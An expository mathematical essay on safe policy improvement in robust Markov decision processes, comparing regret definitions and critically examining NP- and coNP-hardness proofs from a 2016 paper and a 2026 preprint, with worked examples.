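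Giving the two policies separate models is pessimistic in the same way as the separate-bounds test, and it can lead to a worse policy. Petrik and colleagues prove an identical bound for the algorithm that relies on that test, so the bound doesn't reflect the advantage of comparing both policies under the same model. In their two-state example, however, the new problem's solution has a loss of 0, while the test-based algorithm keeps the baseline and has a loss of 1.

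The guarantee is also uninformative unless the two average errors are small. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −20 and 20, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40. The error term is the sum of the two average errors multiplied by 2 × 0.95 / 0.05² = 760. If that sum is more than about 0.053, the error term exceeds 40 and the guarantee excludes nothing. In general, the threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.25 for γ = 0.8 and about 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

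For the previous section's problem with five states and two actions, reducing each average error to half of 0.053 takes about 25,000 records of every state-action pair that the two policies use. Reducing the error term to 4, a tenth of the range, takes a hundred times as many.

When the error term is too large to be useful, the theorem still guarantees that π_S loses no more than the baseline does. For the mail-order firm with its range of 0.25 to 0.75, suppose the true chance of staying is 0.5. Heavy contact is then the best policy, and its average error is 0.25, because customers are active for half the discounted time and the error bound for active customers is 0.5. The baseline's error is 0. With R_max = 9 and γ = 0.8, the error term is 360 × 0.25 = 90, twice the 45 that a customer who never lapsed would be worth. The firm keeps light contact and loses 2.5 a customer, exactly as much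 as the baseline. The bound Φ(π_B) therefore does not guarantee any improvement, since keeping the baseline forever would satisfy it.

An analyst can't calculate either term from data, because both depend on the true model. The guaranteed improvement ζ is more useful for deciding whether to switch, because it depends only on the set and the baseline and gives the tighter bound Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − ζ.

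The error term can't be improved in general. Suppose the baseline's action returns 1 under P* and 1 + ε under another model, while an alternative returns 1 + 2ε under P* and 1 + ε under the other model. The alternative has no guaranteed improvement because the two actions tie under the other model. Keeping the baseline is therefore a solution, with a loss of 2ε under P*. Each policy's return changes by ε between the models, so the loss equals the sum of the two changes. Petrik and colleagues choose ε to match the bound for a single policy. The alternative is also a solution, but slightly lowering its return under the other model would leave the baseline as the only one.

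For comparison, Petrik and colleagues show that the policy that is optimal for the nominal model loses at most

2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × max e(s, a)

They consider this guarantee weaker because it depends on the largest error anywhere. A single action with no records can make it useless, even if neither the best policy nor the baseline ever takes that action. But when the errors are all equal, this guarantee is stronger, because E(π*) + E(π_B) is then twice the largest error. The clear advantage of π_S over the nominal optimum is that π_S is safe.

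### Regret against the best policy for each model

The word "regret" usually has a different meaning in this literature. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, consider a decision maker who doesn't know the rewards in advance. Their regret is the gap between the policy chosen in ignorance and the best policy for someone who knew the true values. For uncertain transitions, the worst case of this regret is

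max_ξ [ max_π′ ρ(π′, ξ) − ρ(π, ξ) ]

The comparison policy π′ changes with the model, whereas Petrik and colleagues compare with the same π_B throughout.

In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) extended this kind of regret to problems in which both rewards and transitions are uncertain. They draw a sample of complete models and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the sample. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) explain in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that this criterion is appealing because it is less conservative than maximising the worst-case return. If a model is bad for every policy, no policy incurs much regret under it, so that model has little influence on the choice of policy.

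The mail-order firm would act differently under the two definitions. Take the range of 0.25 to 0.75 again, with the other rows exact.

| Policy | Return if 25% stay | Return if 75% stay | Largest loss against the baseline | Largest loss against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light contact | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Heavy contact | 18 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy contact with probability 0.82 each month | 18.2 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

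Minimising regret against the baseline means keeping light contact, while minimising regret against the best policy means using heavy contact about 82% of the time, because the firm would otherwise risk missing a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 2. That may be a reasonable gamble, but it isn't safe, because if only a quarter of the customers stay, the firm earns 18.2 instead of the 20 it was already earning.

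The actuator shows the same contrast. A calibration of 1/2 has the smallest regret against the best setting, with a chance of success never more than 0.25 below the best available. This recommendation doesn't depend on the engineer's current setting. If that setting is 1/8, switching to 1/2 could raise the chance of success by up to about 0.52 or lower it by up to about 0.23.

A policy's regret against the baseline never exceeds its regret against the best policy, because the baseline can't outperform the best policy under any model. Minimising regret against the best policy therefore limits how far the firm can fall below the baseline, but the limit is 0 only when some policy is optimal under every model. The right criterion depends on whether there is a policy worth protecting. A manager with a working policy could end up worse off by replacing it, while a planner designing a system from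 scratch has no baseline and may well care most about missed opportunities.

Randomization helps with both kinds of regret. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is in general randomized, though they also give a formulation for settings that permit only deterministic policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers only deterministic policies, mainly because there are finitely many to search. This restriction made little difference on its benchmarks, where small sets of deterministic policies often achieved zero regret, but the paper acknowledges that randomized policies might do better elsewhere.

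Computational results for regret against the best policy don't automatically apply to regret against a fixed baseline, or vice versa. Xu and Mannor prove that minimising worst-case regret against the best policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Lutz and colleagues prove the same for a finite list of models, even when the planner wants only one deterministic policy. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios* connects the two kinds of regret by altering a problem so that a chosen reference policy becomes optimal under every model. Regret against the best policy then equals regret against the reference policy, up to a known constant, and a hardness proof for comparing two policies carries over.

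Rigter and colleagues claimed that their dynamic programming method minimises regret against the best policy exactly and efficiently when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In February 2023, they attached a corrigendum describing an error in the paper. The claim is in any case hard to reconcile with *Adaptive Policy Portfolios*, which proves that minimising this regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The dynamic programming method splits the regret into one contribution per step and lets nature choose the model separately at each step. But each contribution depends on the value of the best policy from that point on, and therefore on the transitions in every state that policy might reach. Nature's choices at different steps remain linked even though the set is rectangular, so the contributions from separate choices need not add up to the regret under any single model.

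## The 2016 proof that the problem is NP-hard

To show that a candidate policy is safe, an analyst needs to compute its guaranteed improvement over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues claim that both this computation and finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement are NP-hard. The central idea of their proof is ingenious, but the proof doesn't establish either claim for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

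### Satisfiability and reductions

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the proof with the formula

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)

The letters are variables, each either true or false. A variable or its negation is a literal, and each bracket is a clause. An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Any assignment with b true satisfies this formula. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists. Stephen Cook proved it NP-hard in 1971, and it is still NP-hard if every clause has exactly three literals.

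A reduction from satisfiability to another problem is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula into an instance of the other problem whose answer shows whether the formula is satisfiable. A fast algorithm for the other problem would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. A reduction in the opposite direction would only show that the other problem is no harder than satisfiability.

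Lutz and colleagues prove their hardness result for regret against the best policy with a short reduction. They build one MDP for each clause. All the MDPs have the same states, one per variable plus two end states, and the same two actions, 0 and 1, which set the variable to false or true. Each MDP gives a reward when an action makes one of its clause's literals true. A deterministic policy chooses one action per state, so it assigns a truth value to each variable, and this assignment is the same in every MDP. The policy's regret is 0 exactly when it collects the reward in every MDP, which means that the assignment satisfies every clause. The example formula becomes two MDPs with six states each.

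A formula would need one process for each clause, but a comparison with a baseline involves only two processes, so Petrik and colleagues need a different construction.

### Nature's choice as a policy for two processes

Once the candidate π and the baseline π_B are both fixed, only nature still has a choice to make. For a single fixed policy, nature's search for the worst model is an ordinary MDP in which nature picks the outcomes. The difference ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) involves two such MDPs, one for what happens under π and one for what happens under π_B. Nature wants a low return in the first and a high return in the second, and it has to follow the same policy ξ in both. (Petrik and colleagues describe this as minimizing both returns, which is right only if the sign of the second is reversed.)

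Either process is easy to solve alone, but solving both together is hard because the best choice for one may be bad for the other. Petrik and colleagues design the two processes so that nature does well in the first by making every clause true and in the second by giving each variable the same value wherever it occurs. Nature can do both only if the formula is satisfiable.

### The states and the two processes

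Each variable has a state in which nature picks T or F. Each literal has a T-state and an F-state, and nature picks 0 or 1 in each. Petrik and colleagues write lᵢⱼ for the j-th literal of the i-th clause, so l₁₁ is the "a" in the first clause and l₂₁ is the "not a" in the second. If a literal's variable is true, nature is supposed to pick 1 in the T-state and 0 in the F-state, written (1, 0). If the variable is false, nature is supposed to pick (0, 1). The rule is the same for negated literals, because the picks describe the variable, but nature is free to break it.

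The clause process, which describes what happens under π, begins at the first literal of the first clause and passes through that literal's states. A plain literal counts as true if nature's picks are (1, 0), and a negated literal if they are (0, 1). The process jumps to the next clause if the literal counts as true and moves to the next literal otherwise. If every clause has a true literal, the process ends with a reward of −1. If some clause has none, the reward is 0, judging by the range of returns that Petrik and colleagues give later.

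The consistency process describes what happens under π_B. It begins at variable a, where nature picks T or F. After T, the process visits the T-states of all the literals that contain a, and after F, it visits their F-states. If nature picks 0 in any of these states, the process ends with a reward of 0. If nature picks 1 every time, the process moves on to the next variable, and after the last variable it ends with a reward of 1. Neither process has any other reward, and γ is 1 for simplicity.

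Each literal needs two states because an MDP has no memory. A single state for l₁₁ would not record whether nature had just picked T or F for a, so there would be no way to determine which value the consistency process should accept. With two states, the state itself records the choice, and 1 always means "consistent".

The published drawing of the consistency process shows only variables a and b. An anonymous referee of Petrik and colleagues' conference paper found the proof hard to follow and asked why states such as those of l₁₃ were missing. The omission is harmless in this example because variables c and d occur only once each, so nature can't be inconsistent about them.

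### Following nature's picks

Suppose nature makes a, b and c true and d false, and picks accordingly in all the literal states. In the clause process, l₁₁ has picks (1, 0) and counts as true, so the first clause passes. In the second clause, "not a" has (1, 0) instead of (0, 1), and d has (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so both count as false. The last literal, b, has (1, 0) and counts as true, so the process ends with −1. In the consistency process, nature picks T for a and then 1 in the T-states of l₁₁ and l₂₁. The other variables pass in the same way, and the process ends with 1. The difference is −1 − 1 = −2.

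Suppose nature tries to satisfy both clauses with a, by picking (1, 0) for l₁₁ and (0, 1) for l₂₁. Both literals count as true, and the clause process again ends with −1. If nature then picks T for a, the consistency process encounters a 0 in the T-state of l₂₁. If nature picks F, it encounters a 0 in the F-state of l₁₁. The consistency process returns 0 either way, so the difference is only −1.

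| Nature's picks | Clause process | Consistency process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c true and d false, the same everywhere | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| a true in the first clause, false in the second | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a, b false and c true, the same everywhere | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) for both literals with a; b false, c true | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, nature tries to cheat by picking 1 in every state for the variable a. This passes the consistency check for both T and F, but the clause process then counts neither "a" nor "not a" as true, so nature gains nothing.

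In general, if some assignment satisfies the formula, nature can copy it into all the states and get −2. Conversely, if nature gets −2, its picks in the variable states define an assignment. Every clause contains a literal that counts as true. If that literal is plain, its F-state has a 0. The consistency process never reached that 0, so it must have taken the T branch, which means that the variable and the literal are both true. The argument for a negated literal is the same with T and F exchanged. Every clause therefore has a true literal, and the assignment satisfies the formula.

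Nature can therefore reduce the difference to −2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm that computed the minimum would decide satisfiability. A safety check addresses the opposite question, whether the difference stays above some threshold for every model, which is why *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the same result as a coNP lower bound.

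The referee also objected that the theorem is incorrect as stated, because an algorithm that receives Ξ as a list of models can try them all. The example has 16 states with two options each (4 for the variables and 12 for the literals), which makes 65,536 deterministic realizations, and each further two-option state doubles the number. This objection concerns the theorem's wording. If the input consists of the nominal model and the error function, as in Petrik and colleagues' definition of Ξ, the input's size grows only polynomially with the formula, and trying every realization takes exponential time.

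### Errors of sign in the printed proof

The signs above differ from those in both the July 2016 preprint and the conference version by Petrik and colleagues. They write that a satisfying assignment gives ρ(π, ξ) = 1 and ρ(π_B, ξ) = −1, which would make the difference +2. The two values should be swapped. In the converse, they assign both returns, 1 and −1, to the baseline, although the −1 belongs to π. They also tie the condition that every clause has a true literal to the baseline's return of 1 instead of the candidate's return of −1. Finally, they describe nature as maximizing the difference, though the problem is to minimize it. Correcting these errors doesn't change the logic of the argument, but a reader who takes the printed lines literally won't be able to follow it.

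### Extending the proof to the search for a policy

Finding the best policy could be easy even if comparing policies is hard, because the best policy might always be one that is simple to compare. Petrik and colleagues therefore build a robust MDP whose best policy requires the analyst to solve the formula.

Their robust MDP has the same states as before, with two actions in each. Action a₁ follows the clause process, with its rewards. Action a₂ follows the consistency process, but every use of it costs 3. The rewards at the end stay the same. The baseline always takes a₂, and the intended solution, π′, always takes a₁. (The two processes begin in different states, whereas a single MDP has one starting distribution. An extra starting state, from which a₁ leads to the first literal and a₂ to variable a, takes care of this.)

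The penalty of 3 for taking a₂ prevents any other policy from outperforming π′, whose return is between −1 and 0. Any other policy follows the same path as π′ until it first takes a₂. If it takes a₂ even once, it loses at least 3 and can gain at most 1 at the end, so its return on that path is at most −2. (Petrik and colleagues give −3, which omits the final reward.) Therefore π′ does at least as well as every other policy, randomized or not, under every model.

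The baseline pays the charge at every step. Let k be the number of variables plus the number of literals, which is 4 + 6 = 10 in the example. Petrik and colleagues put the baseline's return between 3k and 3k + 1, but since the charges are losses, the intended range must be −3k to −3k + 1. If the formula is satisfiable, nature's best pick gives a difference of

−1 − (−3k + 1) = 3k − 2

which is 28 in the example. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the difference is supposed to be larger than that for every pick. Anyone who could compute the largest guaranteed improvement would then know whether the formula is satisfiable.

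### One pick that steers two actions

The objections from here on are original analysis rather than published criticism, so they deserve as much scrutiny as the proof.

In the T-state of l₁₁, a pick of 1 moves the clause process to the literal's F-state, while the same pick moves the consistency process to the T-state of l₂₁. If the candidate and the baseline took the same action in that state, they would have the same distribution over next states, because a model has only one for each state-action pair. The two processes then couldn't differ as the proof requires.

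If they instead take different actions, as in the extended construction, nature's picks for a₁ and a₂ belong to different state-action pairs, and neither restricts the other in an (s,a)-rectangular set. Nature can then satisfy the clauses with one set of picks and pass the consistency check with another.

The unsatisfiable formula "a and not a" shows the consequence. It has two clauses with one literal each. For action a₁, nature picks (1, 0) for the first literal and (0, 1) for the second, and the clause process ends with −1. For action a₂, nature picks T for the variable and 1 in both T-states, and the consistency process ends with 1. Without the charges, the difference is −2, which was supposed to be possible only for a satisfiable formula.

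The same happens with every formula in which no clause is empty. Two policies that never take the same action share no uncertain choice, so bounding their returns separately gives the exact answer, and each bound is easy to compute. So if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the instances that Petrik and colleagues construct are easy. They contain nothing like the standing offer that both policies use in the mail-order example.

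The proof does work if nature must make the same choice for a₁ and a₂ within each state but can choose freely from one state to the next. The set is then s-rectangular, and comparing the two policies is NP-hard by the argument above. Another referee asked whether the NP-hardness of minimizing the returns of two MDPs at once was a new result, and whether the proof covered that general problem. The proof does cover the problem of finding one policy for two arbitrary MDPs with the same states and actions, where one return is lowered and the other raised. It does not establish whether two policies in one (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP can ever produce such a pair.

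A link between nature's picks makes the problem hard, and such links can also make a single policy hard to evaluate, as in the Hamiltonian cycle proof. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for r-rectangular sets, in which r common factors drive the transitions, and evaluation is already hard for r = 1. He reduces from Clique, the problem of finding a large group of vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. In the 2016 construction, however, the links stay within each state and either policy is easy to evaluate alone, so the hardness comes entirely from comparing the two.

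### A charge that nature can cut short

The extension to the outer problem has a second flaw, which would remain even if the set did link a₁ with a₂. The extension assumes that the baseline incurs the charge k times under every realization. But the consistency process stops at the first 0 it reaches, and the baseline incurs no further charges after that.

In the example, nature can pick T for a and then 0 in the T-state of l₁₁. The baseline has then incurred the charge twice and returns −6 instead of something near −30. Nature can still satisfy both clauses through b, so π′ returns −1. The difference is −1 − (−6) = 5, far below 28, the intended minimum for a satisfiable formula. The charge gives nature a reason to fail the consistency check as early as possible, but the proof requires nature to try to pass it.

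The proof's test for unsatisfiable formulas never detects one. The test requires the largest guaranteed improvement to exceed 3k − 2. Nature can always end the consistency process after two charges, and no policy returns more than 1, so the largest guaranteed improvement is at most 1 + 6 = 7. An unsatisfiable formula has at least one variable and two literals, so k is at least 3 and 3k − 2 is at least 7.

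This flaw is easy to repair by having a failed check lead into a row of waiting states, each with the same charge, until the baseline has incurred the charge k times. The total charge in the example is then 30 whatever nature does, and nature's choices affect only the final reward. With a₁ and a₂ linked, the smallest difference is 28 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 29 if it isn't. The policy π′ is still the best, because the other policies can reach the waiting states only by taking a₂. But this repair doesn't add the missing link, so the extended proof still holds only for s-rectangular sets.

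### Randomized picks and the remark about discounting

In the second half of their argument, Petrik and colleagues assume that nature picks either 0 or 1. But an uncertainty set built from L1 bounds also contains the probabilities in between, such as a 70% chance of 1. They remark that a discount factor removes the assumption, because the highest return in the consistency process may then be achievable only by a deterministic policy. They add that "appropriately increasing" this return completes the proof.

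Discounting doesn't have that effect. If nature picks 1 in all the T-states and F-states for a, the T and F branches are equally long and both succeed, so nature can choose between them at random and still get the highest possible return, whatever the discount factor. Discounting also means that satisfiable formulas no longer share a single target value, because the clause process ends sooner when true literals come early, and the final −1 is then discounted less.

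The proof works without the remark. Neither process can visit a state twice, so each return is linear in the probability that nature picks 1 in any one state, with its other picks held fixed. The difference between the returns is then also linear, so nature can replace a randomized pick in that state with a fixed 0 or 1 without doing worse. Repeating this state by state gives a deterministic realization that is at least as good for nature. For an unsatisfiable formula, randomized picks therefore can't push the difference below −1.

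Petrik and colleagues allow γ = 1, so they could have used this argument unchanged. The argument also works for a discount factor below 1 if it is close enough to 1 that the final rewards lose less than a quarter of their value on the longest path. The smallest difference is then below −1.5 for a satisfiable formula and at least −1 for an unsatisfiable one.

The shape of the L1 set causes a smaller problem. Setting the nominal probabilities of two next states to 0.5 each and the error bound to 1 lets nature choose freely between them, but it also lets nature move up to half of the probability to any third state, including the one that pays −1. The two-way choices in the proof therefore require a list of permitted next states in addition to the error bounds. Analysts often have such a list, but the definition of Ξ doesn't include one.

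### The verdict of the 2026 paper

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios*, by Kasper Engelen, Sebastian Junges, Guillermo Pérez and Marnix Suilen, also treats the 2016 proof as incomplete. In a footnote, they credit Petrik and colleagues with stating that policy comparison is hard but add that the result was "proved only under a restrictive constraint imposed on the policies".

The footnote doesn't identify the constraint. Since the 2016 proof treats nature's realization as a policy, the most likely candidate is the requirement that nature make the same pick for two different actions. The footnote could also refer to the restriction to deterministic realizations, but that restriction is harmless. The 2026 proof needs neither constraint, because its two policies take the same action wherever nature sets the value of a literal and differ only afterwards.

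## The 2026 proof and where the difficulty comes from

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios*, a preprint from August 2026, proves that comparing two fixed policies is coNP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The proof works for deterministic policies in models without cycles where each uncertain choice has only two possible outcomes. As in the 2016 proof, one policy tests whether every clause has a true literal, and the other tests whether each variable has the same value wherever it occurs. In the 2026 proof, however, nature makes its choices before the two policies take different actions.

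### One outcome for both policies

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses the transition probabilities independently for each action, so two policies that take different actions in a state can face unrelated probabilities there. Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen avoid this by giving every uncertain state, which they call a selector, a single action. A selector leads to outcome 1 with probability p and to outcome 0 otherwise, and nature may set p anywhere between 0 and 1. Both policies must take the selector's only action, so they face the same p. Each outcome is a separate state where the two policies take different actions, but those actions have deterministic results, so nature cannot treat the policies differently there.

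Nature chooses p independently for each selector, so the set is rectangular. The mail-order firm's standing offer is similar, since light and heavy contact share it and differ again only once a customer is active. Such shared choices are common in practice, because a new policy that differs from the baseline in only a few states shares most of its uncertain choices with it.

An analyst who describes the uncertainty by L1 bounds still needs a list of permitted next states, as in the 2016 proof.

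### The clause policy and the consistency policy

Every literal in the formula has two selectors, a true-selector and a false-selector, which do the same job as the T-state and F-state in the 2016 proof. Outcomes (1, 0) mean that the literal's variable is true, and (0, 1) that it is false. Each variable also has a selector, where nature chooses the variable's value.

The baseline is the clause policy, which follows the clause process of 2016. The clause check passes if every clause has a true literal.

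The candidate is the consistency policy. It draws one of the n variables uniformly at random, whereas the consistency process of 2016 checked all of them. Nature chooses the variable's value, and the process visits the matching selectors of all the literals that contain that variable. The variable passes if every outcome is 1.

A pass is worth 1 to the baseline and −1 to the candidate. If nature sets every p to 0 or 1, the amount by which the candidate falls short is therefore

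ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π, ξ) = (1 if the clause check passes, otherwise 0) + (share of variables that pass)

Discounting would change this sum because the paths differ in length. Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen therefore insert idle states until every path takes the same number of steps, H, and set the final payoffs to γ^(−H) and −γ^(−H), which are worth exactly 1 and −1 when discounted to the start. Their discount factor γ is 0.9025, so for H = 30 the payoffs are about 22 and −22. The number of digits in the payoffs grows linearly with H, so the construction stays polynomial in size.

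Nature maximizes the shortfall. If some assignment satisfies the formula, nature copies it into all the selectors and the shortfall is 2. If no assignment satisfies it, there are two cases.

1. The clause check fails. The shortfall is then at most 1, even if every variable passes.
2. The clause check passes. At least one variable must then be inconsistent, or its values would satisfy the formula, so the shortfall is at most 1 + (n − 1)/n = 2 − 1/n.

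As in the 2016 construction, neither policy can reach the same selector twice, so values of p strictly between 0 and 1 don't help nature. An algorithm that could determine whether the shortfall ever exceeds 2 − 1/(2n) would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

The formula "a and not a" is a good test because the 2016 construction gives the wrong answer for it in a rectangular set. To pass the clause check, nature needs the outcomes (1, 0) for the first literal and (0, 1) for the second. If nature names a as true, the second literal's true-selector gives 0, and if it names a as false, the first literal's false-selector gives 0. The variable fails either way, and the shortfall is 1, as the bound 2 − 1/n requires for n = 1.

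### A formula with six literals

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios* illustrates the construction with a formula that, with the variables renamed, is

(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or c)

Suppose that nature makes a and b true and c false.

| Clause | Literal | True-selector, false-selector | Does the literal count as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1 | not b | 1, 0 | no |
| 1 | c | 0, 1 | no |
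| 2 | not a | 1, 0 | no |
| 2 | b | 1, 0 | yes |
| 2 | c | 0, 1 | no |

Under the clause policy, the process immediately finds a true literal in the first clause and jumps to the second. There "not a" counts as false and b as true, so the check passes. Under the consistency policy, drawing a leads to the true-selectors of the first and fourth literals, drawing b leads to the true-selectors of the second and fifth, and drawing c leads to the false-selectors of the third and sixth. All six selectors give 1, so the shortfall is 2.

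Now suppose that nature makes b true and the other two variables false, so the first clause has no true literal. If nature changes the outcomes for the literal a in that clause from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the clause check passes. But a then fails its consistency check whichever value nature names, because its two literals disagree.

| Nature's picks | Clause check | Variables that pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
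| a and b true, c false | passes | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| b true, a and c false | fails | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| the same, but a true in the first clause only | passes | 2 of 3 | 5/3 |

The last figure is as much as nature could ever get from an unsatisfiable formula with three variables.

### Checking the variables one after another

Checking all the variables in sequence, instead of using the random draw, would make the candidate's result depend on every variable, but it would also introduce cycles. In the example, the process would go from the last literal that contains a, in the second clause, back to the first literal that contains b, in the first clause. The clause policy moves in the opposite direction, from the first clause to the second. A third policy that combined actions from both could then return to a state it had already visited. With the random draw, every path moves forward through the formula,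 so no policy can do this.

Checking the variables in sequence leads to a stronger conclusion. This argument is a variation on the published proof and does not appear in the preprint, although its authors check variables in sequence for another theorem. The candidate receives a reward of 1 at the start, so its return is 0 if all the variables pass and 1 if any fails. The baseline's return is 1 if the clause check passes and 0 otherwise. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the candidate does at least as well as the baseline under every model. If it is satisfiable, the baseline's return is 1 and the candidate's is 0 under some model.

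Each of the two policies still visits a selector at most once, so nature again gains nothing from intermediate probabilities. It is therefore coNP-hard to distinguish a policy that is safe under every model from one that could lose everything the baseline earns. Approximation is also hard, because any method that always estimated the guaranteed improvement to within less than half of that loss could be used to decide satisfiability.

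### Finding a bad model and proving that there is none

Deciding whether the candidate falls short by more than t under some model is in NP if neither policy can return to an uncertain choice that both of them use. Such a model serves as the proof of a "yes" answer. Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen show that, under this condition, at least one of the worst models is an extreme model, meaning a corner of the uncertainty set. Its probabilities are therefore fractions with a limited number of digits. A checker confirms that the model belongs to the set, solves the value equations for both policies and compares their returns. The hardness proof shows that the problem is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete.

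The opposite question, whether the shortfall is at most t under every model, is coNP-complete. If every safe policy had a short proof of its safety, NP and coNP would therefore be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt. The distinction hardly matters for an algorithm that computes the guaranteed improvement, since both questions can be answered from that one number.

An uncertain choice that only one of the policies uses adds no difficulty, even if it lies on a cycle, because that policy's return is a ratio of two linear functions of the choice's probabilities. Such a ratio always reaches its maximum and minimum at corners of the uncertainty set.

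### A policy that looks safe at both extremes

If both policies use an uncertain choice and one of them can return to it, the worst model may lie in the interior of the set. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios* shows this with a small model that can be viewed as a task that may need several attempts. Each attempt takes one period and fails with an unknown probability x, anywhere from 0 to 1. A success leads to a state worth 2. The discount factor is 1/2, so a success on the first attempt is worth 1 at the start. After a failure, the baseline spends one period going back to the start and tries again, while the candidate gives up.

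The candidate's return is 1 − x. The baseline's return satisfies

ρ(π_B) = ½ × [ (1 − x) × 2 + x × ½ ρ(π_B) ]

which gives ρ(π_B) = (1 − x) / (1 − x/4). Subtracting the candidate's return leaves a shortfall of

x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

| Chance of failure x | Baseline | Candidate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 0.058 |
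| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate is worse than the baseline under every model in the set except the two extremes, where the policies perform equally. An analyst who tested only those two models would wrongly declare the candidate safe. The policies tie there because trying again helps only if the first attempt can fail and a later one can succeed, and each extreme rules out one of these.

The shortfall is largest where its derivative is zero, at the solution of x² − 8x + 4 = 0 between 0 and 1. This is x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.536, where the shortfall is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072. The argument for extreme models fails because the baseline can face the same x many times, so its return is no longer linear in x. The candidate's return is linear, and the difference between the two can rise and then fall.

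With a single uncertain choice, calculus or a fine grid of values solves the problem. But with 20 such choices, a grid of only 10 values for each has 10²⁰ points.

### Sums of square roots

The worst model in the last example has an irrational probability, so nobody can give it to a checker as a fraction. Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen use this fact to prove a separate hardness result. For any integer m ≥ 2, they build a loop with one shared uncertain choice, in which the baseline takes one more step than the candidate to complete the loop. Without the extra step, the largest shortfall would be at an extreme. They choose the rewards so that the largest shortfall is exactly C − √m, where C is a fraction that depends on m. For m = 2, this is about 1.559 − 1.414 = 0.145.

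The proof then combines many loops. The process enters one of them at random, and larger rewards compensate for the small chance of entering any particular loop. Because the set is rectangular, nature can choose the worst probability for each loop separately, so the largest total shortfall is the sum of the loops' largest shortfalls. Deciding whether this total stays below a threshold requires deciding whether a sum of square roots is at least a given integer.

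A calculator can answer that question in most cases, but two different sums can be extremely close. For example, √5 + √18 and √10 + √11 differ by only about 0.0002, and longer sums can agree to many more digits. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to separate them, and the problem isn't known to be in NP. This result matters less in practice than coNP-hardness because it is relevant only when the shortfall almost exactly equals the threshold, so an analyst who wants the guaranteed improvement to three decimal places can ignore it.

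### An upper limit on the difficulty

Exact comparison is always possible in principle, even with cycles, because one can state a policy's safety as a single claim about real numbers. The claim is that the shortfall is at most t for all transition probabilities in the set and all values that satisfy the two policies' value equations under those probabilities. These equations have exactly one solution for each model, so the claim is true if and only if the candidate meets the threshold.

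The claim consists of polynomial equations and inequalities that must hold for all real values of the variables. The class of problems that reduce to such claims is called the universal theory of the reals, written ∀ℝ. It contains coNP, since an equation can force a variable to equal 0 or 1, and it lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. For rectangular sets with shared choices on cycles, policy comparison is coNP-hard and no harder than ∀ℝ, but its exact complexity is an open question.

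### Uncertainty sets that link state-action pairs

Without rectangularity, policy comparison is as hard as any problem in ∀ℝ. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios* proves this by constructing, for any given polynomial, a policy whose return equals it. For p − p², one branch of the process gives a reward of 1 if a choice with success probability p succeeds. Another branch gives a reward of −1 if two further choices, each with success probability p, both succeed. (The rewards again compensate for discounting and for the chance of entering each branch.) If nature can set the three probabilities independently, it can raise the return to 1 by making the first choice succeed and the others fail. If all three must equal p, the return is at most 1/4, at p = 1/2, so the maximum is again in the interior, this time without any cycle.

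The other policy earns 0, so comparing the two means checking whether the polynomial is ever positive. Since it faces no uncertainty, all the difficulty comes from evaluating the first policy. The same is true of r-rectangular sets in general, though Grand-Clément shows that, under further assumptions, one can convert such a set into an (s,a)-rectangular one by adding states.

Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen prove that, for rectangular models, comparing the baseline with a portfolio of candidates is ∀ℝ-complete when only the best candidate under each model counts. This holds even for deterministic policies in models without cycles. With a portfolio, the worst case can lie between the extremes. For example, if one candidate falls short by x and another by 1 − x, the shortfall of the better one is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

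### Choosing a policy

The preprint also covers the search for a policy, but there it measures regret against the best policy for each model.

| What the planner chooses | Uncertainty set | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One randomized policy | (s,a)-rectangular | NP-hard, coNP-hard, and at least as hard as comparing two sums of square roots |
| One deterministic policy | (s,a)-rectangular, no cycles | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
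| One randomized policy | linked | at least as hard as ∀ℝ |
| Up to k randomized policies | linked | ∃∀ℝ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where both the choice and the reply are short strings of bits. ∃∀ℝ is its counterpart for real numbers and contains all four problems in the table. These proofs are recent and much longer than the one for comparing two policies, which a patient reader can check by hand, so they deserve more caution.

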